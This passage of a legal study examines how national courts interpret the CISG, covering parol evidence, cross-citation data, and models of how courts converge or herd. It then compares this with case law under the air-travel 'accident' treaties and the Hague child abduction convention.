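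American courts disagreed about the effect of this. In *Beijing Metals* (1993), a federal appeals court applied the Texas version of the parol evidence rule and said, without analysis, that the rule would apply whether or not the Convention governed the contract.

Five years later, in *MCC-Marble*, another appeals court took the opposite view. The president of a Florida tile retailer had agreed on a purchase with an Italian manufacturer at a trade fair in Milan. He spoke no Italian but signed the manufacturer's Italian-language order form. A statement below the signature line recorded that the buyer knew and approved the terms on the back. Those terms required complaints by certified letter within ten days and let the seller cancel if the buyer paid late.

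The retailer later withheld payment, saying the tiles were of poor quality, and the manufacturer stopped deliveries. The retailer produced sworn statements from its president, the translator and the manufacturer's own former commercial director, who had negotiated the deal. All three said that neither side had meant the printed terms to apply. The trial court refused to let these statements override a signed document and decided for the manufacturer without a trial. The appeals court reversed. It held that the Convention rejects the parol evidence rule, so the statements raised a question that needed a trial. It acknowledged, however, that whoever decided the facts might find the statements "simply too incredible to believe".

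Cross objects that the court asked the wrong question. Article 8 requires a judge to consider the negotiations, but "due consideration" does not specify how much weight they deserve. When the Convention was drafted, Canada proposed limiting the use of witnesses to contradict a written contract, but the other delegates refused. Scholars cite this refusal as proof that the Convention excludes the parol evidence rule. Cross replies that Canada was trying to amend Article 11, on the form of contracts, and that the delegates rejected only a fixed bar on evidence and did not decide that a signed document deserves no special weight.

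She also uses foreign case law against a ruling that scholars praise for its international outlook. In 1992, a German appeal court in Hamm heard a dispute over frozen bacon. The German buyer claimed the parties had orally agreed that each delivery would go ahead only if the authorities had not rejected the one before. But the buyer had accepted the Italian seller's terms by fax without mentioning any condition. The court presumed that the written documents were complete and correct, considered the buyer's witness evidence, and found it too weak to overcome that presumption.

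The judges in *MCC-Marble* reported that they had searched the Pace database for foreign rulings on the parol evidence rule and found none. The CLOUT summary of the Hamm case would not have helped them because, as Cross points out, it mentions neither the buyer's evidence about the oral condition nor the court's reasons for rejecting it. The judges therefore relied on scholars, who mostly agreed that the Convention rejects the American rule.

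A rule that admits evidence also has different effects in different courts. A German judge can hear a witness, reject the evidence and move on to the next point. An American judge who finds a genuine dispute of fact must send the case to trial, which is so expensive that most parties settle first. Cross estimates that between 85 and 95 percent of American lawsuits end without a trial. She worries that almost any sworn statement could now get a weak case to trial, and that American firms will exclude the Convention to avoid this.

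Her concern is reasonable, but *Mitchell Aircraft* (1998) illustrates it better than *MCC-Marble*. In *MCC-Marble*, the person who had negotiated for the manufacturer supported the buyer's account, which is much stronger evidence than a buyer's word alone, even if the manufacturer called him a disgruntled former employee. In *Mitchell Aircraft*, a federal court in Illinois relied on *MCC-Marble* to let a seller argue that a contract for aircraft parts numbered 729640 was really for the parts it had on hand, numbered 708254. Even in that case, Cross concedes that ordinary Illinois law might have allowed the evidence, because the contract was arguably ambiguous.

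Cross admits that critics could see the German presumption as domestic law in disguise. Schlechtriem and Schwenzer, in a later edition of a leading German commentary, deny that Articles 8 and 11 contain a general preference for written statements. *Analysis of the Cultural Homeward Trend in International Sales Law* rejects her wider conclusion that domestic readings may make the Convention more acceptable, arguing that this would encourage courts to apply it carelessly. Her narrower proposal does not depend on that conclusion. A judge can consider the negotiations, as Article 8 requires, and still want strong evidence before departing from a detailed document that both sides signed.

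A committee of New York lawyers raised similar worries about certainty with the CISG Advisory Council. In its Opinion 3 of 2004, the Council called *MCC-Marble* the leading American case and confirmed that the parol evidence rule does not apply under the Convention. It added that parties who want the written text to prevail can say so in the contract. The Council lists seven rulings that cite the opinion. All are American, as one would expect if the opinion mainly addresses an American problem, and the latest is from Arizona in February 2025.

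The question has also arisen in a purely domestic dispute. In *Thompson v Cameron* (2002), New Zealand's High Court noted that Article 8 of the Convention allows evidence of negotiations, while the country's traditional contract law did not. According to UNCITRAL, the judge thought it unclear whether domestic law should change to match, and decided the case under the traditional law.

Courts have not fully converged since then. *Interpretation of Party Intention under the CISG* (Liu, 2026), a master's thesis at Lund University, finds that Chinese courts rely too much on the written terms, that American courts move back and forth between the parol evidence rule and the Convention, and that German courts come closest to applying Article 8 as intended. China's declaration excluding unwritten contracts, which it withdrew only in 2013, may have contributed to its courts' reliance on the written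 terms. Liu's praise for the German courts is compatible with Cross's account of them, since a judge can start from a presumption in favor of the document and still consider all the other evidence.

### Why courts agreed on safety rules

An early, reasoned ruling by a high court probably helped, because it gave later judges a starting point. But it cannot be the whole explanation. The Bundesgerichtshof discussed safety rules and notice periods in the same judgment, so its standing was the same on both questions, yet Austria's Supreme Court has accepted the German approach to safety rules while keeping its own two-week period for notice.

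The rule on safety standards rests on the idea that a buyer is better placed than a foreign seller to know the law in the buyer's country. A judge in Vienna or Christchurch can assess that idea and then ask the same questions about the facts. No comparable argument shows that a month is the right period rather than a fortnight. Both are defensible, and an Austrian judge's main reason to switch would be that other courts use the longer one. Article 7 makes that reason relevant, but it does not specify which court's period the judge should adopt.

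The safety test was also easy to accept because it leaves judges considerable freedom. Two courts can agree that a seller is responsible if it should have known the rules, and still disagree about whether seven earlier sales are enough to show that it should have. If the rule were a fixed number of days, such a disagreement would be visible at once. Some of the apparent agreement about safety rules may therefore end when courts have to decide closer cases.

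A conflict with local procedure makes it harder for courts to agree, but the American cases show that it does not always prevent agreement. The court in *MCC-Marble* gave up a familiar American rule, while the court in *Zapata* kept one. The wording of the Convention may explain part of the difference, since Article 8 expressly mentions negotiations and Article 74 does not mention lawyers' fees. Clear wording was not enough by itself, though, because the judges in *Beijing Metals* also had Article 8 before them and did not analyze it.

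Four questions are too few to separate these causes, and the courts did not choose them at random. *Smallmon* combined foreign rulings that mostly agreed, a test the judge could state in a few lines, and her refusal to use domestic law even though both sides had offered it.

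## How often courts cite one another, and when copying produces agreement

In *Smallmon*, Justice French drew on German, American and French rulings. Scholars notice and praise judgments like hers, so these judgments are a poor guide to what courts usually do. Researchers have therefore counted citations across many rulings. Their counts suggest that most courts seldom cite foreign rulings, and that the others mostly cite courts in a few neighboring countries whose language they read. The counts are much weaker evidence of whether the courts end up agreeing.

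A judge cites a foreign ruling by naming it, and follows it only if it affects the decision. Two courts agree only if they give the article the same meaning. Citing, following and agreeing often do not occur together. The Ontario judge in the cork case cited the American ruling, followed it on the first order and was inclined to reject it on the later ones. Two courts can also agree without citing each other, because the text is plain or because both have relied on the same opinion of the CISG Advisory Council.

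### Citations under the Sales Convention

CISG-online records which rulings on the Convention cite which others, and publishes two rankings based on citations across borders. *Most frequently cited CISG decisions (international citations only)* ranks rulings by how often decisions in other jurisdictions have cited them, as a sign of their impact. *CISG decisions making most cross-citations to other CISG decisions (international citations only)* ranks rulings by how many foreign decisions they cite, as a sign of how much foreign case law informed them.

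Rankings like these describe the courts that cite most. They don't show what share of courts cite nothing, and they favor older rulings, which have had more years to collect citations. They also give every citation the same weight, so a foreign case that the Vigevano judgment cites on a point the judge did not have to decide counts as much as one the judge argued against.

Finding out how often ordinary judgments mention foreign rulings requires reading a whole set of judgments, including unremarkable ones. Neumann did this for Germany and China using the Pace database (the Albert H. Kritzer CISG Database), which held 2,789 decisions on 26 September 2012. Of these, 1,790 came from national courts, and 990 of those were available in English. Only seven countries had more than 50 decisions available in English. Neumann chose Germany and China because their legal systems differ so much, and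 dropped the cases in which the court had not applied the Convention. That left 258 German decisions and 42 Chinese ones.

Neumann recorded the kinds of source that the court itself referred to in each decision, leaving out any that only the lawyers had mentioned. Every German decision and 98 percent of the Chinese ones referred to the Convention's articles. The German courts cited scholarly works in 78 percent of their decisions and domestic law in 56 percent. They referred to the Convention's underlying principles in 9 percent and to foreign rulings in 5 percent, or about 13 of 258 decisions. The Chinese courts cited domestic law in half of their decisions and scholarship in none. Neumann saw no sign that either country's courts had changed their habits over time.

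The 5 percent figure may understate how much foreign case law reaches German judges, because the scholarly works they cite can report foreign rulings. Neumann accepts this but worries that heavy reliance on such works will produce a German style of applying the Convention. Schwenzer's check of recent German rulings suggests the worry is justified.

The sample has a bias that could work in the opposite direction. It includes only rulings that someone reported and someone else thought worth translating. If translators prefer rulings with full reasons, the share of all German judgments that cite a foreign ruling could be below 5 percent. Some countries that had belonged to the Convention for years, including South Korea, Singapore, Poland and Sweden, are almost absent from the database because they had reported few rulings or none. This is one reason Neumann did not generalize to all member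 states.

Neumann also looked at how courts used one disputed concept, good faith, which comes closer to measuring agreement. German courts referred to it in 32 of 247 decisions, sometimes as a principle of the Convention and sometimes as a concept of German law. Only one of 42 Chinese decisions mentioned it, and that court took it from Chinese law. The courts hardly shared an approach, but a single Chinese case is weak evidence, and the other Chinese courts may not have needed the concept. Neumann does not conclude that any of the decisions had the wrong outcome. A court that cites only the Convention's text may still read it as foreign courts do.

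### Who cites whom in Europe

When judges look abroad, they choose from a short list of courts. *A Network Analysis of Judicial Cross-Citations in Europe* (Siems, 2022) covers the supreme courts for private law in the 28 countries that belonged to the European Union before the United Kingdom left. These courts cited one another 2,967 times from 2000 to 2018. The data cover private law in general, not just the Sales Convention.

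Austria's Supreme Court cited Germany's 1,038 times, which is more than a third of all the citations among the 756 possible combinations of a citing court and a cited one. Ireland's court cited the UK's 192 times, but its rate was higher, at 28 percent of the number of decisions in the database (686), compared with just under 6 percent for Austria (17,621 decisions). The next highest rates were for Cyprus citing the United Kingdom (2.9 percent) and Luxembourg citing France (2.4 percent). If one ignores links of fewer than five citations, the courts of six countries have no connection to any other, and those of Denmark and Sweden are connected only to each other. In an earlier study by Siems and Martin Gelter of ten European courts from 2000 to 2007, Austrian citations of German rulings and Irish citations of English ones also made up more than half of the total of 1,430.

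Siems then tested what explains the pattern. Ordinary regression assumes that observations are independent, but in this network one court's habits affect 27 combinations at once. Siems therefore compared the real network with 2,000 random rearrangements of it to see how often a relationship as strong would arise by chance. Because the Irish figure is so extreme, Siems also ran the analysis twice with the highest values capped.

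Language had the strongest effect. Courts cited each other more if their countries shared a native language, and also if more people in the citing country could read the cited court's language. The next strongest factor was whether the cited court's country had once ruled the citing court's country. Legal family had no significant effect, even when Siems tested the broad grouping (common law and civil law) separately from the finer one (branches such as French and German). National wealth made no difference. Population had a weak effect that was significant in only some versions of the analysis. Courts in small countries tend to cite those in large ones more than the reverse, but few courts cite those in Italy, Spain or Poland, which are also large.

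Legal family had no significant effect, but Siems warns that this does not prove it has none. Former rule may absorb some of the influence of legal family, because its effect comes mainly from Cyprus, Ireland and Malta citing the UK court, and Siems classifies all four countries as common law. Former rule fits the data better than legal family because it predicts citations in one direction only, and British judges seldom cite the other three courts. Shared language may be a proxy for something wider, such as reading the same books and newspapers. Together, the factors explained between 21 and 34 percent of the variation, depending on how extreme values were treated.

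If judges who apply the Sales Convention behave in the same way, they will consult a few courts that write in familiar languages, although Article 7 gives them no reason to prefer those courts. The data end in 2018, before judges could get a readable machine translation of a whole judgment within minutes. Language may therefore have less effect now, but nobody seems to have repeated the measurement.

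A court can cite another often and still disagree with it. No European supreme court cites another as often as Austria's cites Germany's, yet the Austrian court has kept its two-week period for reporting defects, while German courts allow about a month.

Selective citation makes the counts even harder to interpret. Siems and colleagues found that courts usually cite a foreign ruling because it supports their result or reasoning, and less often to point out a difference. This is natural, since a judgment has to justify a decision, but it means that citation counts can be high even when courts disagree. Suppose the courts of ten countries are split five to five on a question, and each court cites the four foreign rulings on its own side. The ten judgments would look well informed and contain 40 foreign citations, but the courts would disagree as much as before.

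Measuring whether courts follow the rulings they cite is even harder, because it requires knowing what each court would have decided without those rulings, which is seldom clear from its judgment. The best substitute is to look for courts that changed their practice after they began citing foreign rulings.

### Arbitration law and sales law in Australia

Australian courts have made such a change in arbitration but not in sales. Hayward compares how they treat the two bodies of law, both of which require an international reading. In *TCL v Castel*, a 2014 arbitration case, the Full Federal Court gave special weight to rulings from Singapore, Hong Kong and New Zealand, three nearby common-law systems. Of the 46 foreign citations in the judgment, 18 were to those three places.

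The losing party in the arbitration had complained of unfair procedure, and the court used cases from all three places to explain why such a complaint cannot serve as a disguised appeal on the merits. Later Australian judgments relied on Singaporean and Hong Kong rulings for the principle that courts should interfere with arbitration as little as possible. Australia's highest court has recently endorsed that principle twice, citing Singaporean cases both times. Before 2010 some Australian courts had interfered more than the New York Convention and UNCITRAL's Model Law envisage, so practice has moved toward the foreign rulings that judges now cite. Those rulings can't explain the whole change, because the Australian parliament also amended the arbitration statute in 2010.

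Language and geography make Singapore, Hong Kong and New Zealand convenient sources for Australian judges, but Hayward doubts that convenience fully explains the citations, since summaries of arbitration cases from dozens of countries are available in English. All three, unlike England, France and Switzerland, have also adopted the Model Law, so their judges work from nearly the same text as Australian judges. Singapore and Hong Kong are also among the world's leading centers for arbitration, so an Australian judge who cites them is citing important international authorities as well as neighbors.

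The same approach fails for the Sales Convention because the three places have so little case law on it. Hayward searched for every ruling up to 2 December 2024 that mentioned the local arbitration statute or the Convention. The arbitration counts start from the date each place brought the Model Law into force, and all the counts include passing mentions.

| Place | Rulings mentioning the arbitration statute | Rulings mentioning the Sales Convention | Rulings applying the Convention |
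|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 1,476 | 20 | 0 |
| Hong Kong | 388 | 6 | 0 |
| New Zealand | 716 | 29 | 3, and 1 indirectly |

Thirteen of Singapore's 20 rulings arose from arbitrations, where the court does not review how the arbitrators decided the sales dispute. Most of the rest compare the Convention with Singaporean contract law or quote a clause that excludes it. All six Hong Kong rulings mention such clauses, and China extended the Convention to Hong Kong only in December 2022. New Zealand's rulings include the two *Smallmon* judgments, which Hayward recommends to Australian judges as a model.

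Australian judges get little help with the Sales Convention from their usual foreign sources, but that may not be why they read it through domestic law, and Hayward expressly does not claim that it is. New Zealand judges get no more help from Singapore and Hong Kong than Australian judges do, and they have fewer Convention cases of their own, 29 against Australia's 61. They still gave the Convention an international reading in *Smallmon*.

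Hayward suggests that the wording of the statutes may explain this difference. New Zealand's statute makes the Convention a code that replaces domestic sales law wherever the Convention applies. The Australian statutes refer to inconsistency between the Convention and local law, and some judges have declined to apply the Convention because they saw no inconsistency. New Zealand judges may also be more willing to use foreign law in general, although Hayward could not confirm this statistically. The comparison supports statutory wording as a cause more strongly than the American evidence does, but it rests on a handful of New Zealand judgments.

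Australian judges also had plenty of foreign rulings available in English. In December 2024 the Pace database had 482 American rulings on the Convention and 49 Canadian ones. But an Australian court that relied on the American rulings could also have adopted a good deal of the Uniform Commercial Code. Foreign rulings help only if they interpret the treaty rather than their own country's law.

### Two courts that each move part of the way

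Courts can sincerely follow foreign rulings and still never agree, as a simple model shows. Suppose a number can express a court's reading of an article, such as the number of days a buyer has to report a defect. Under its own domestic law, court A would choose 0 and court B would choose d; these are their home readings. The courts rule in turn, and each new ruling is a weighted average of the court's own home reading, with weight h between 0 and 1, and the other court's last ruling, with weight 1 − h.

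A's new ruling = h × 0 + (1 − h) × B's last ruling

B's new ruling = h × d + (1 − h) × A's last ruling

Suppose d = 100, h = 0.5, and B has already ruled 100. A moves halfway from its home reading of 0 toward B's ruling, and rules 50. B averages that with its home reading of 100, and rules 75. A then rules 37.5, B 68.75, A about 34 and B about 67. The rulings settle at 33.3 for A and 66.7 for B. Each court has then moved a third of the way toward the other, and further cases don't bring them any closer.

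The general result takes two steps. Once the rulings have settled, each court's new ruling equals its last one. Call the settled gap g, meaning B's ruling minus A's. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives

g = h·d − (1 − h)·g

The last term is negative because each court looks at the other's ruling, which reverses the order of the subtraction. Collecting the terms in g gives g·(2 − h) = h·d, and therefore

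g = h·d / (2 − h)

With d = 100, the gap is about 33 if h = 0.5 and about 5 if h = 0.1. It falls to 1 only if both courts give their home readings a weight of about 2 percent, and it disappears only if h is zero.

The gap persists because each judge starts again from domestic law in every case and so gives up part of the court's earlier movement toward the foreign reading. If each court instead averaged the foreign ruling with its own last ruling on the treaty, the gap would shrink with every ruling. With equal weights, it would halve each time, falling from 100 to about 3 after five rulings and eventually to nothing.

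The two courts may give their home readings different weights. If A's weight is h₁ and B's is h₂, the same steps lead to a gap of h₁·h₂·d / (h₁ + h₂ − h₁·h₂). If A never moves (h₁ = 1), the gap is h₂·d, so even a very open court B, with h₂ = 0.1, stays 10 away from A when d = 100. But if either court gives its home reading no weight, the gap closes completely, whatever the other does. Agreement therefore requires only one court to set aside its home reading, and Article 7 does not specify which.

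The model assumes that there are only two courts, that each knows the other's latest ruling and understands it correctly, and that the weights and home readings never change. It also applies only to questions on which courts can meet partway, such as the length of a notice period or an interest rate, and not to yes-or-no questions, such as whether the Convention governs set-off. The model also leaves out scholarship, which can move a court without any foreign ruling. When scholars persuaded German courts to lengthen the time for notice, the courts went past Austria's two weeks instead of partway toward it. The model shows that regular and honest use of foreign rulings is not enough to produce uniformity, but it does not predict what courts will do.

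Even a small gap between the rulings would not show that the courts had read the treaty well, because the equations do not include the treaty's meaning. In the equal case, the two rulings settle on either side of 50, the midpoint between the two domestic laws.

### When later courts follow earlier ones

On a yes-or-no question, a court must either accept the foreign reading or reject it. Daughety and Reinganum (1999), in *Stampede to Judgment*, model how this can lead courts to follow one another. In their model, each American appeals court has some private information about how the supreme court would interpret the law and can also see what other appeals courts have decided in similar cases. Each court sensibly combines the two. As rulings accumulate, later courts rely more on the earlier decisions and less on their own information. In the article's example, earlier decisions had upheld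 a basic provision of a law, and the US Supreme Court then struck the provision down.

A simpler version shows the size of the risk. Suppose an article has two possible readings, one of them right, and a court that thinks for itself finds the right one 70 percent of the time. The courts rule one after another, and each can see how earlier courts ruled but not how good their reasons were. Each therefore gives an earlier independent ruling the same weight as its own view. If the earlier rulings are tied, or one reading leads by a single ruling, the court decides for itself. Once one reading leads by two, a court that favors the other is outvoted and follows the majority, as does every later court.

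The chance of error follows from looking at the courts in pairs. The first two are both right with a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and both wrong with a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. In the remaining 42 percent of cases they disagree, their rulings cancel out, and the next two courts start afresh with the same odds. Sooner or later a pair agrees, and all later courts follow it. The chance that this pair is wrong is

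0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.155

The courts therefore settle on the wrong reading about 15.5 percent of the time. Following others helps, since this is about half the error rate of a single court. But after a pair has agreed, no court is still testing the question for itself, so a hundred rulings in a row for the same reading may contain no more evidence than the first two. On average, fewer than four courts judge the question independently.

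Now suppose that nine courts decide without seeing one another's rulings. The majority is wrong if at most four of them are right, which has a probability of 9.9 percent (7.4 percent for exactly four, 2.1 percent for exactly three and 0.4 percent for two or fewer). With five independent courts the probability is 16.3 percent, so an endless line of courts that follow one another is only slightly more reliable than a majority of five that do not.

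The Condorcet jury theorem shows that if each member of a group is more likely to be right than wrong, and the members judge independently, a majority is more likely to be right than any one member, and becomes more reliable as the group grows. *The law of other states*, by Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein, applied the theorem to whether courts should consult foreign law. (Eric Posner is a law professor, not the Judge Posner who decided *Zapata*.) If most states have made the same legal choice, that is a reason to think the choice is good, provided that they made a real judgment on the question, their circumstances are similar enough, and they decided independently. Courts applying the Sales Convention meet the similarity condition better than most because they interpret the same articles, but a court that has copied an earlier ruling fails the independence condition.

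*On learning from others*, Posner and Sunstein's 2007 reply to critics, defends the theorem as the strongest reason for consulting other states' law but warns, among other things, that foreign courts may share a systematic bias. Such a bias can make a majority worse than a single court. If nine courts are all pulled toward the same mistake by domestic habits, and each has only a 40 percent chance of being right, the majority is wrong 73 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for one court. The homeward trend does not usually produce a shared bias worldwide, because courts in different countries lean toward different domestic laws. But it can within a group of countries with similar laws, and those are often the countries whose rulings a judge can most easily read.

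Spiekermann and Goodin (2012), in *Courts of Many Minds*, also use the jury theorem to examine what happens when courts influence one another in sequence. In practice, a judge therefore needs to consider both the number of foreign rulings and how many of those courts worked the question out for themselves.

Written reasons are the main protection against herding, and the simple model leaves them out. A real judge can read an earlier ruling, see that its argument is weak and refuse to follow it, even if ten other courts have followed it. The protection fails when a judge sees only the result, as in many short summaries, or when the earlier court gave hardly any reasons. It also fails when later courts repeat a conclusion with more confidence than the first court had. The Louisiana court did this when it treated the German court's "maybe" about safety rules as a holding, and New Zealand's Court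 of Appeal then cited both courts. The rule may well be right, but the agreement of these three courts is weak evidence for it, because fewer than three examined the point independently.

### Agreement and correctness

Courts that copy one another and courts that think independently succeed at different things.

| How the courts decide | Chance that the wrong reading prevails | Do the courts agree? |
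|---|---|---|
| One court, alone | 30% | Does not arise |
| In turn, following any reading that is two rulings ahead | 15.5% | Yes, from that point on |
| Nine courts independently, with a count of the majority | 9.9% | All nine agree only about 4% of the time |

The independent courts give the best evidence of what the treaty means, but a trader would almost always find at least one of the nine applying a different rule. The courts that follow one another give the trader the same answer everywhere, but that answer is more likely to be wrong. Evidence that courts agree is therefore not evidence that they are correct, or vice versa.

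How much a wrong answer matters depends on the question. In Daughety and Reinganum's model, the right reading is the one the supreme court would adopt. The Sales Convention has no such court, so "right" can only mean the reading that its text, structure and purpose best support. On some questions, several readings are equally well supported. For example, neither a fortnight nor a month is the correct period for reporting a defect. If every court copied whichever period came first, traders would gain certainty and lose very little. On other questions, the answer is in the text. If courts everywhere copied *Forberich* and treated Article 79 like section 2-615 of the Uniform Commercial Code, they would agree but deprive buyers of remedies the Convention leaves them.

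A shared mistake is also harder to correct without a common court. In Daughety and Reinganum's example, the Supreme Court ended the herding with one decision. Under the Sales Convention, a judge who thinks the prevailing reading is wrong must either depart from it, which breaks the uniformity that courts are meant to promote under Article 7, or follow it, which adds one more ruling to the apparent consensus.

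Judges could reduce this conflict by stating what they would have decided without the foreign rulings, even when they follow those rulings. Later courts could count these independent opinions separately from the courts' actual decisions. If nine courts did this and then all adopted the majority's reading, they would all agree, with an error rate of 9.9 percent instead of 15.5. But somebody would have to collect the nine opinions, and the earliest courts would have to reopen questions they had already decided. The buyers and sellers in those courts' cases would have to wait, or accept rulings that might soon be out of date.

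## Other treaties left to national courts: air travel, child abduction, refugees and bribery

Governments have little at stake in most disputes under the Sales Convention, since it hardly matters to them whether a winery or a cork maker wins. They also have little at stake in injured airline passengers' claims, which depend on a treaty too. But treaties on child abduction, refugees and bribery require states to send children abroad, shelter people they might prefer to deport, and prosecute their own exporters. National courts apply all these treaties, and private litigants cannot appeal to a court with authority over all the member states.

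### Air travel and the word "accident"

The Warsaw Convention of 1929 and its successor, the Montreal Convention of 1999, make an airline liable if an "accident" on board, or during boarding or disembarking, kills or injures a passenger. The passenger does not have to prove fault. Neither treaty defines "accident", and courts have little to guide them in interpreting it uniformly, because the treaties have no uniform interpretation clause and no official collection of rulings like CLOUT. The Warsaw preamble does mention the advantage of uniform rules on liability.

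The usual definition of "accident" comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Air France v. Saks* (1985). Valerie Saks felt severe pain in her left ear as her flight from Paris descended to Los Angeles, and became permanently deaf in it. All the evidence indicated that the cabin pressure system had worked normally. The court held that an accident is "an unexpected or unusual event or happening that is external to the passenger", so her body's reaction to a normal descent did not qualify.

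The court relied mainly on the wording. The treaty makes airlines liable for an "accident" that injures a passenger but for any "occurrence" that damages baggage, so the two words presumably differ in meaning. The accident must also cause the injury, so an injury alone is not enough. Because the drafters wrote in French, the court checked the term's meaning in French law. It gave "considerable weight" to the views of other member states' courts, although it found few rulings on the point and discussed only one, from Paris. In *El Al Israel Airlines, Ltd. v. Tsui Yuan Tseng* (1999), the same court cited a House of Lords ruling to support its view that the Warsaw Convention excludes claims under local law, so a passenger who cannot show an accident may have no claim.

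The *Saks* definition did not settle whether a failure to act can be an accident. In January 1998 Abid Hanson, a doctor with asthma, flew from Athens to San Francisco three rows in front of the smoking section. A flight attendant refused three times to move him and said the plane was full, although it had 11 empty seats. He died on board. In *Olympic Airways v. Husain* (2004), six U.S. Supreme Court justices held that the refusal was an accident and rejected the airline's argument that only positive acts count as events.

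Justice Scalia dissented, partly because appeal courts in England and Australia had just held that inaction could not be an accident. He gave three reasons to follow those courts: foreign readings are evidence of what the parties originally understood, the parties presumably wanted their courts to agree, and foreign appeal judges deserve serious consideration as a courtesy. Justice O'Connor, who had written *Saks*, joined this part of his opinion. The majority answered in a footnote that neither country's highest court had ruled yet, that the facts were different, and that the English judges had described Hanson's death as the result of an accident.

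The footnote was right about the English judges' conclusion, but they had reached it by treating the attendant's refusal as an action. Scalia's best point was that the majority could have done the same, though he thought the facts did not support it. Had it done so, Hanson's family would still have won, and the American court would not have adopted a rule that contradicted the English one. The English court had also relied heavily on an American appeal ruling and analyzed several other foreign ones, so the conflict did not come from its judges ignoring foreign law.

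The English and Australian rulings concerned deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that passengers blamed on long hours in cramped seats and on airlines' failure to warn them. Trial judges in London and Melbourne first reached opposite conclusions, according to Mondaq's *Deep Vein Thrombosis* (2003). Appeal courts in both countries then decided for the airlines. The House of Lords unanimously upheld the English decision in 2005. Australia's highest court upheld the Australian one the same year by six to one, according to the ODG archive (2005), which records discussions among private-law scholars.

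The main judgment in the High Court of Australia's *Povey v Qantas Airways Limited* (2005) avoided the dispute about inaction. Neither side had argued that *Saks* or *Husain* was wrong. The judges asked what had happened on board, and Brian Povey himself claimed that conditions on his flights between Sydney and London had been standard. They refused to treat the lack of a warning as a "failure", because that would assume a duty to warn and bring the common law of negligence into the treaty. They noted that English and American appeal courts had reached the same result. Justice McHugh dissented and would have let Povey try to prove that the crew had caused his illness by discouraging him from moving around.

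English, Australian and American courts therefore agree that ordinary flight conditions and the absence of a warning do not make a blood clot an accident. The law is less clear when a crew responds badly to a medical emergency. The majority in *Husain* thought that a crew's refusal to divert for a dying passenger would be an accident, but Scalia pointed out that an American appeals court had ruled the other way on much the same facts in 1997. By October 2026 the US Supreme Court had declined another chance to clarify the definition. According to Law360's *Justices Skip American Airlines Teen In-Flight Death Suit*, the case concerned a 14-year-old who died of cardiac arrest on board.

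A larger disagreement has developed with the European Union. The Montreal Convention became part of EU law in 2004, so the Court of Justice in Luxembourg interprets it for all the EU's members. In *Niki Luftfahrt* (2019), a case about a six-year-old girl scalded when a cup of coffee tipped over, the court defined an accident as "an unforeseen, harmful and involuntary event", without requiring the event to be external to the passenger. Taken literally, "involuntary" might exclude a hijacking, which American courts have long treated as an accident, though the court presumably meant involuntary on the passenger's part.

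The missing requirement mattered three years later, in the case of a woman who broke her arm when she fell on the stairs while leaving a plane in Vienna, carrying her son. An Austrian court found that the steps were wet but not slippery, and could not determine why she fell. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Austrian Airlines (Exoneration de la responsabilite du transporteur aerien)* (2022) that the unexplained fall was an accident. England's Court of Appeal had rejected that view in 2008. *Tearing up the definition of ‘accident’ under the Montreal Convention* (2022), a note from the barristers at Deka Chambers, points out that the EU court never mentioned *Saks*. The court's own Advocate General, who advises the judges before they decide, had cited rulings from many member states and recommended the opposite answer.

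In January 2023 the English High Court ruled on the case of a Ryanair passenger who had slipped on water and de-icing fluid that others had carried in on their shoes. According to Deka Chambers' *The interpretation of the word ‘Accident’* (2023), the judge considered the EU ruling but gave it little persuasive value because its reasoning was so brief. She kept to the *Saks* approach, and the passenger lost because wet floors are to be expected after de-icing.

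The EU court has departed from American case law on other points too. In 2022 it held that purely psychological harm can be a "bodily injury", and Deka Chambers' *The Court of Justice of the European Union and the Montreal Convention* (2023) says that the court generally ignores rulings from elsewhere. *Air Passenger Rights Case Law Developments*, a survey covering August 2025 to March 2026, includes a more recent ruling by the court that a pet counts as baggage, which limits what an airline owes for it.

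The judges in *Niki Luftfahrt* insisted that the treaty's terms need a uniform and autonomous interpretation. They kept Austrian law out but did not consult foreign courts, so their reading is uniform only within the EU. A court with authority over some of a treaty's members reduces the number of different readings. It can also make the remaining difference harder to remove, because a judge in Vienna who finds *Saks* more convincing cannot follow it.

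### Child abduction and a parent's veto on travel

The 1980 Hague Convention on international child abduction applies when a parent takes a child abroad, or keeps the child there, in breach of the other parent's custody rights. The court where the child now is must order a prompt return to the country where the child habitually lived, with a few exceptions, chiefly for a grave risk of harm. It leaves custody decisions to the courts of that country. More than 100 countries have joined, and studies for the Hague Conference by Nigel Lowe and Victoria Stephens counted more than 2,000 return requests in 2015 and again in 2021.

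This treaty has better tools than the Sales Convention. The Hague Conference runs INCADAT, a free database of leading abduction rulings launched in 1999. It offers summaries in English, French and often Spanish, and commentary on how courts have treated each disputed point. The Conference also publishes guides to good practice and holds regular meetings where governments review how the treaty is working.

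Its most unusual tool is the International Hague Network of Judges, first proposed at a judicial seminar in 1998. Each participating country designates one or more sitting judges, and the network has well over 100 members. A member tells colleagues at home about the treaty and answers questions from judges abroad. If a judge in London worries that a mother will face arrest when she returns with her child, the network can put that judge in touch with one in the other country, who can explain what protection the courts there could order. Members meet, know whom to ask, and hear about foreign rulings without waiting for a lawyer to find them, but they do not rule on each other's cases or vote on what the treaty means.

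Courts have often had to decide whether a parent who can only veto a child's removal from the country has "rights of custody". The treaty requires a child's return only for a breach of custody rights, not visiting rights, and it defines custody rights to include the right to determine the child's place of residence. England's Court of Appeal held in the late 1980s that a veto qualifies, in a case about a mother who had brought her child from Australia. Courts in Israel, Austria, South Africa and Germany later took a similar view. Canada's Supreme Court suggested in 1994 that a veto attached to a permanent custody order might not qualify, and French courts were divided.

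American courts at first ruled the other way. In *Croll v. Croll* (2000), a federal appeals court in New York refused to return a girl to Hong Kong, and the majority found the foreign cases too few and too divided to help. Judge Sonia Sotomayor dissented, relying partly on those cases. She had joined the Supreme Court by the time it decided *Abbott v. Abbott* (2010), in which an American mother had taken her son from Chile to Texas without the British father's consent, which Chilean law required. The court held by six votes to three that the father's veto was a right of custody, and Sotomayor joined the majority.

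The majority reasoned that a parent who can forbid a move abroad helps to determine where the child lives. It then reviewed the foreign rulings and found broad acceptance of this reading. It had another reason to consult them, since the American implementing statute expressly recognizes the need for "uniform international interpretation". Justice Stevens, dissenting, doubted that there was any such consensus, and the Canadian and French rulings gave him some basis for this. But several of the courts the majority counted had given full reasons of their own rather than just copying other courts.

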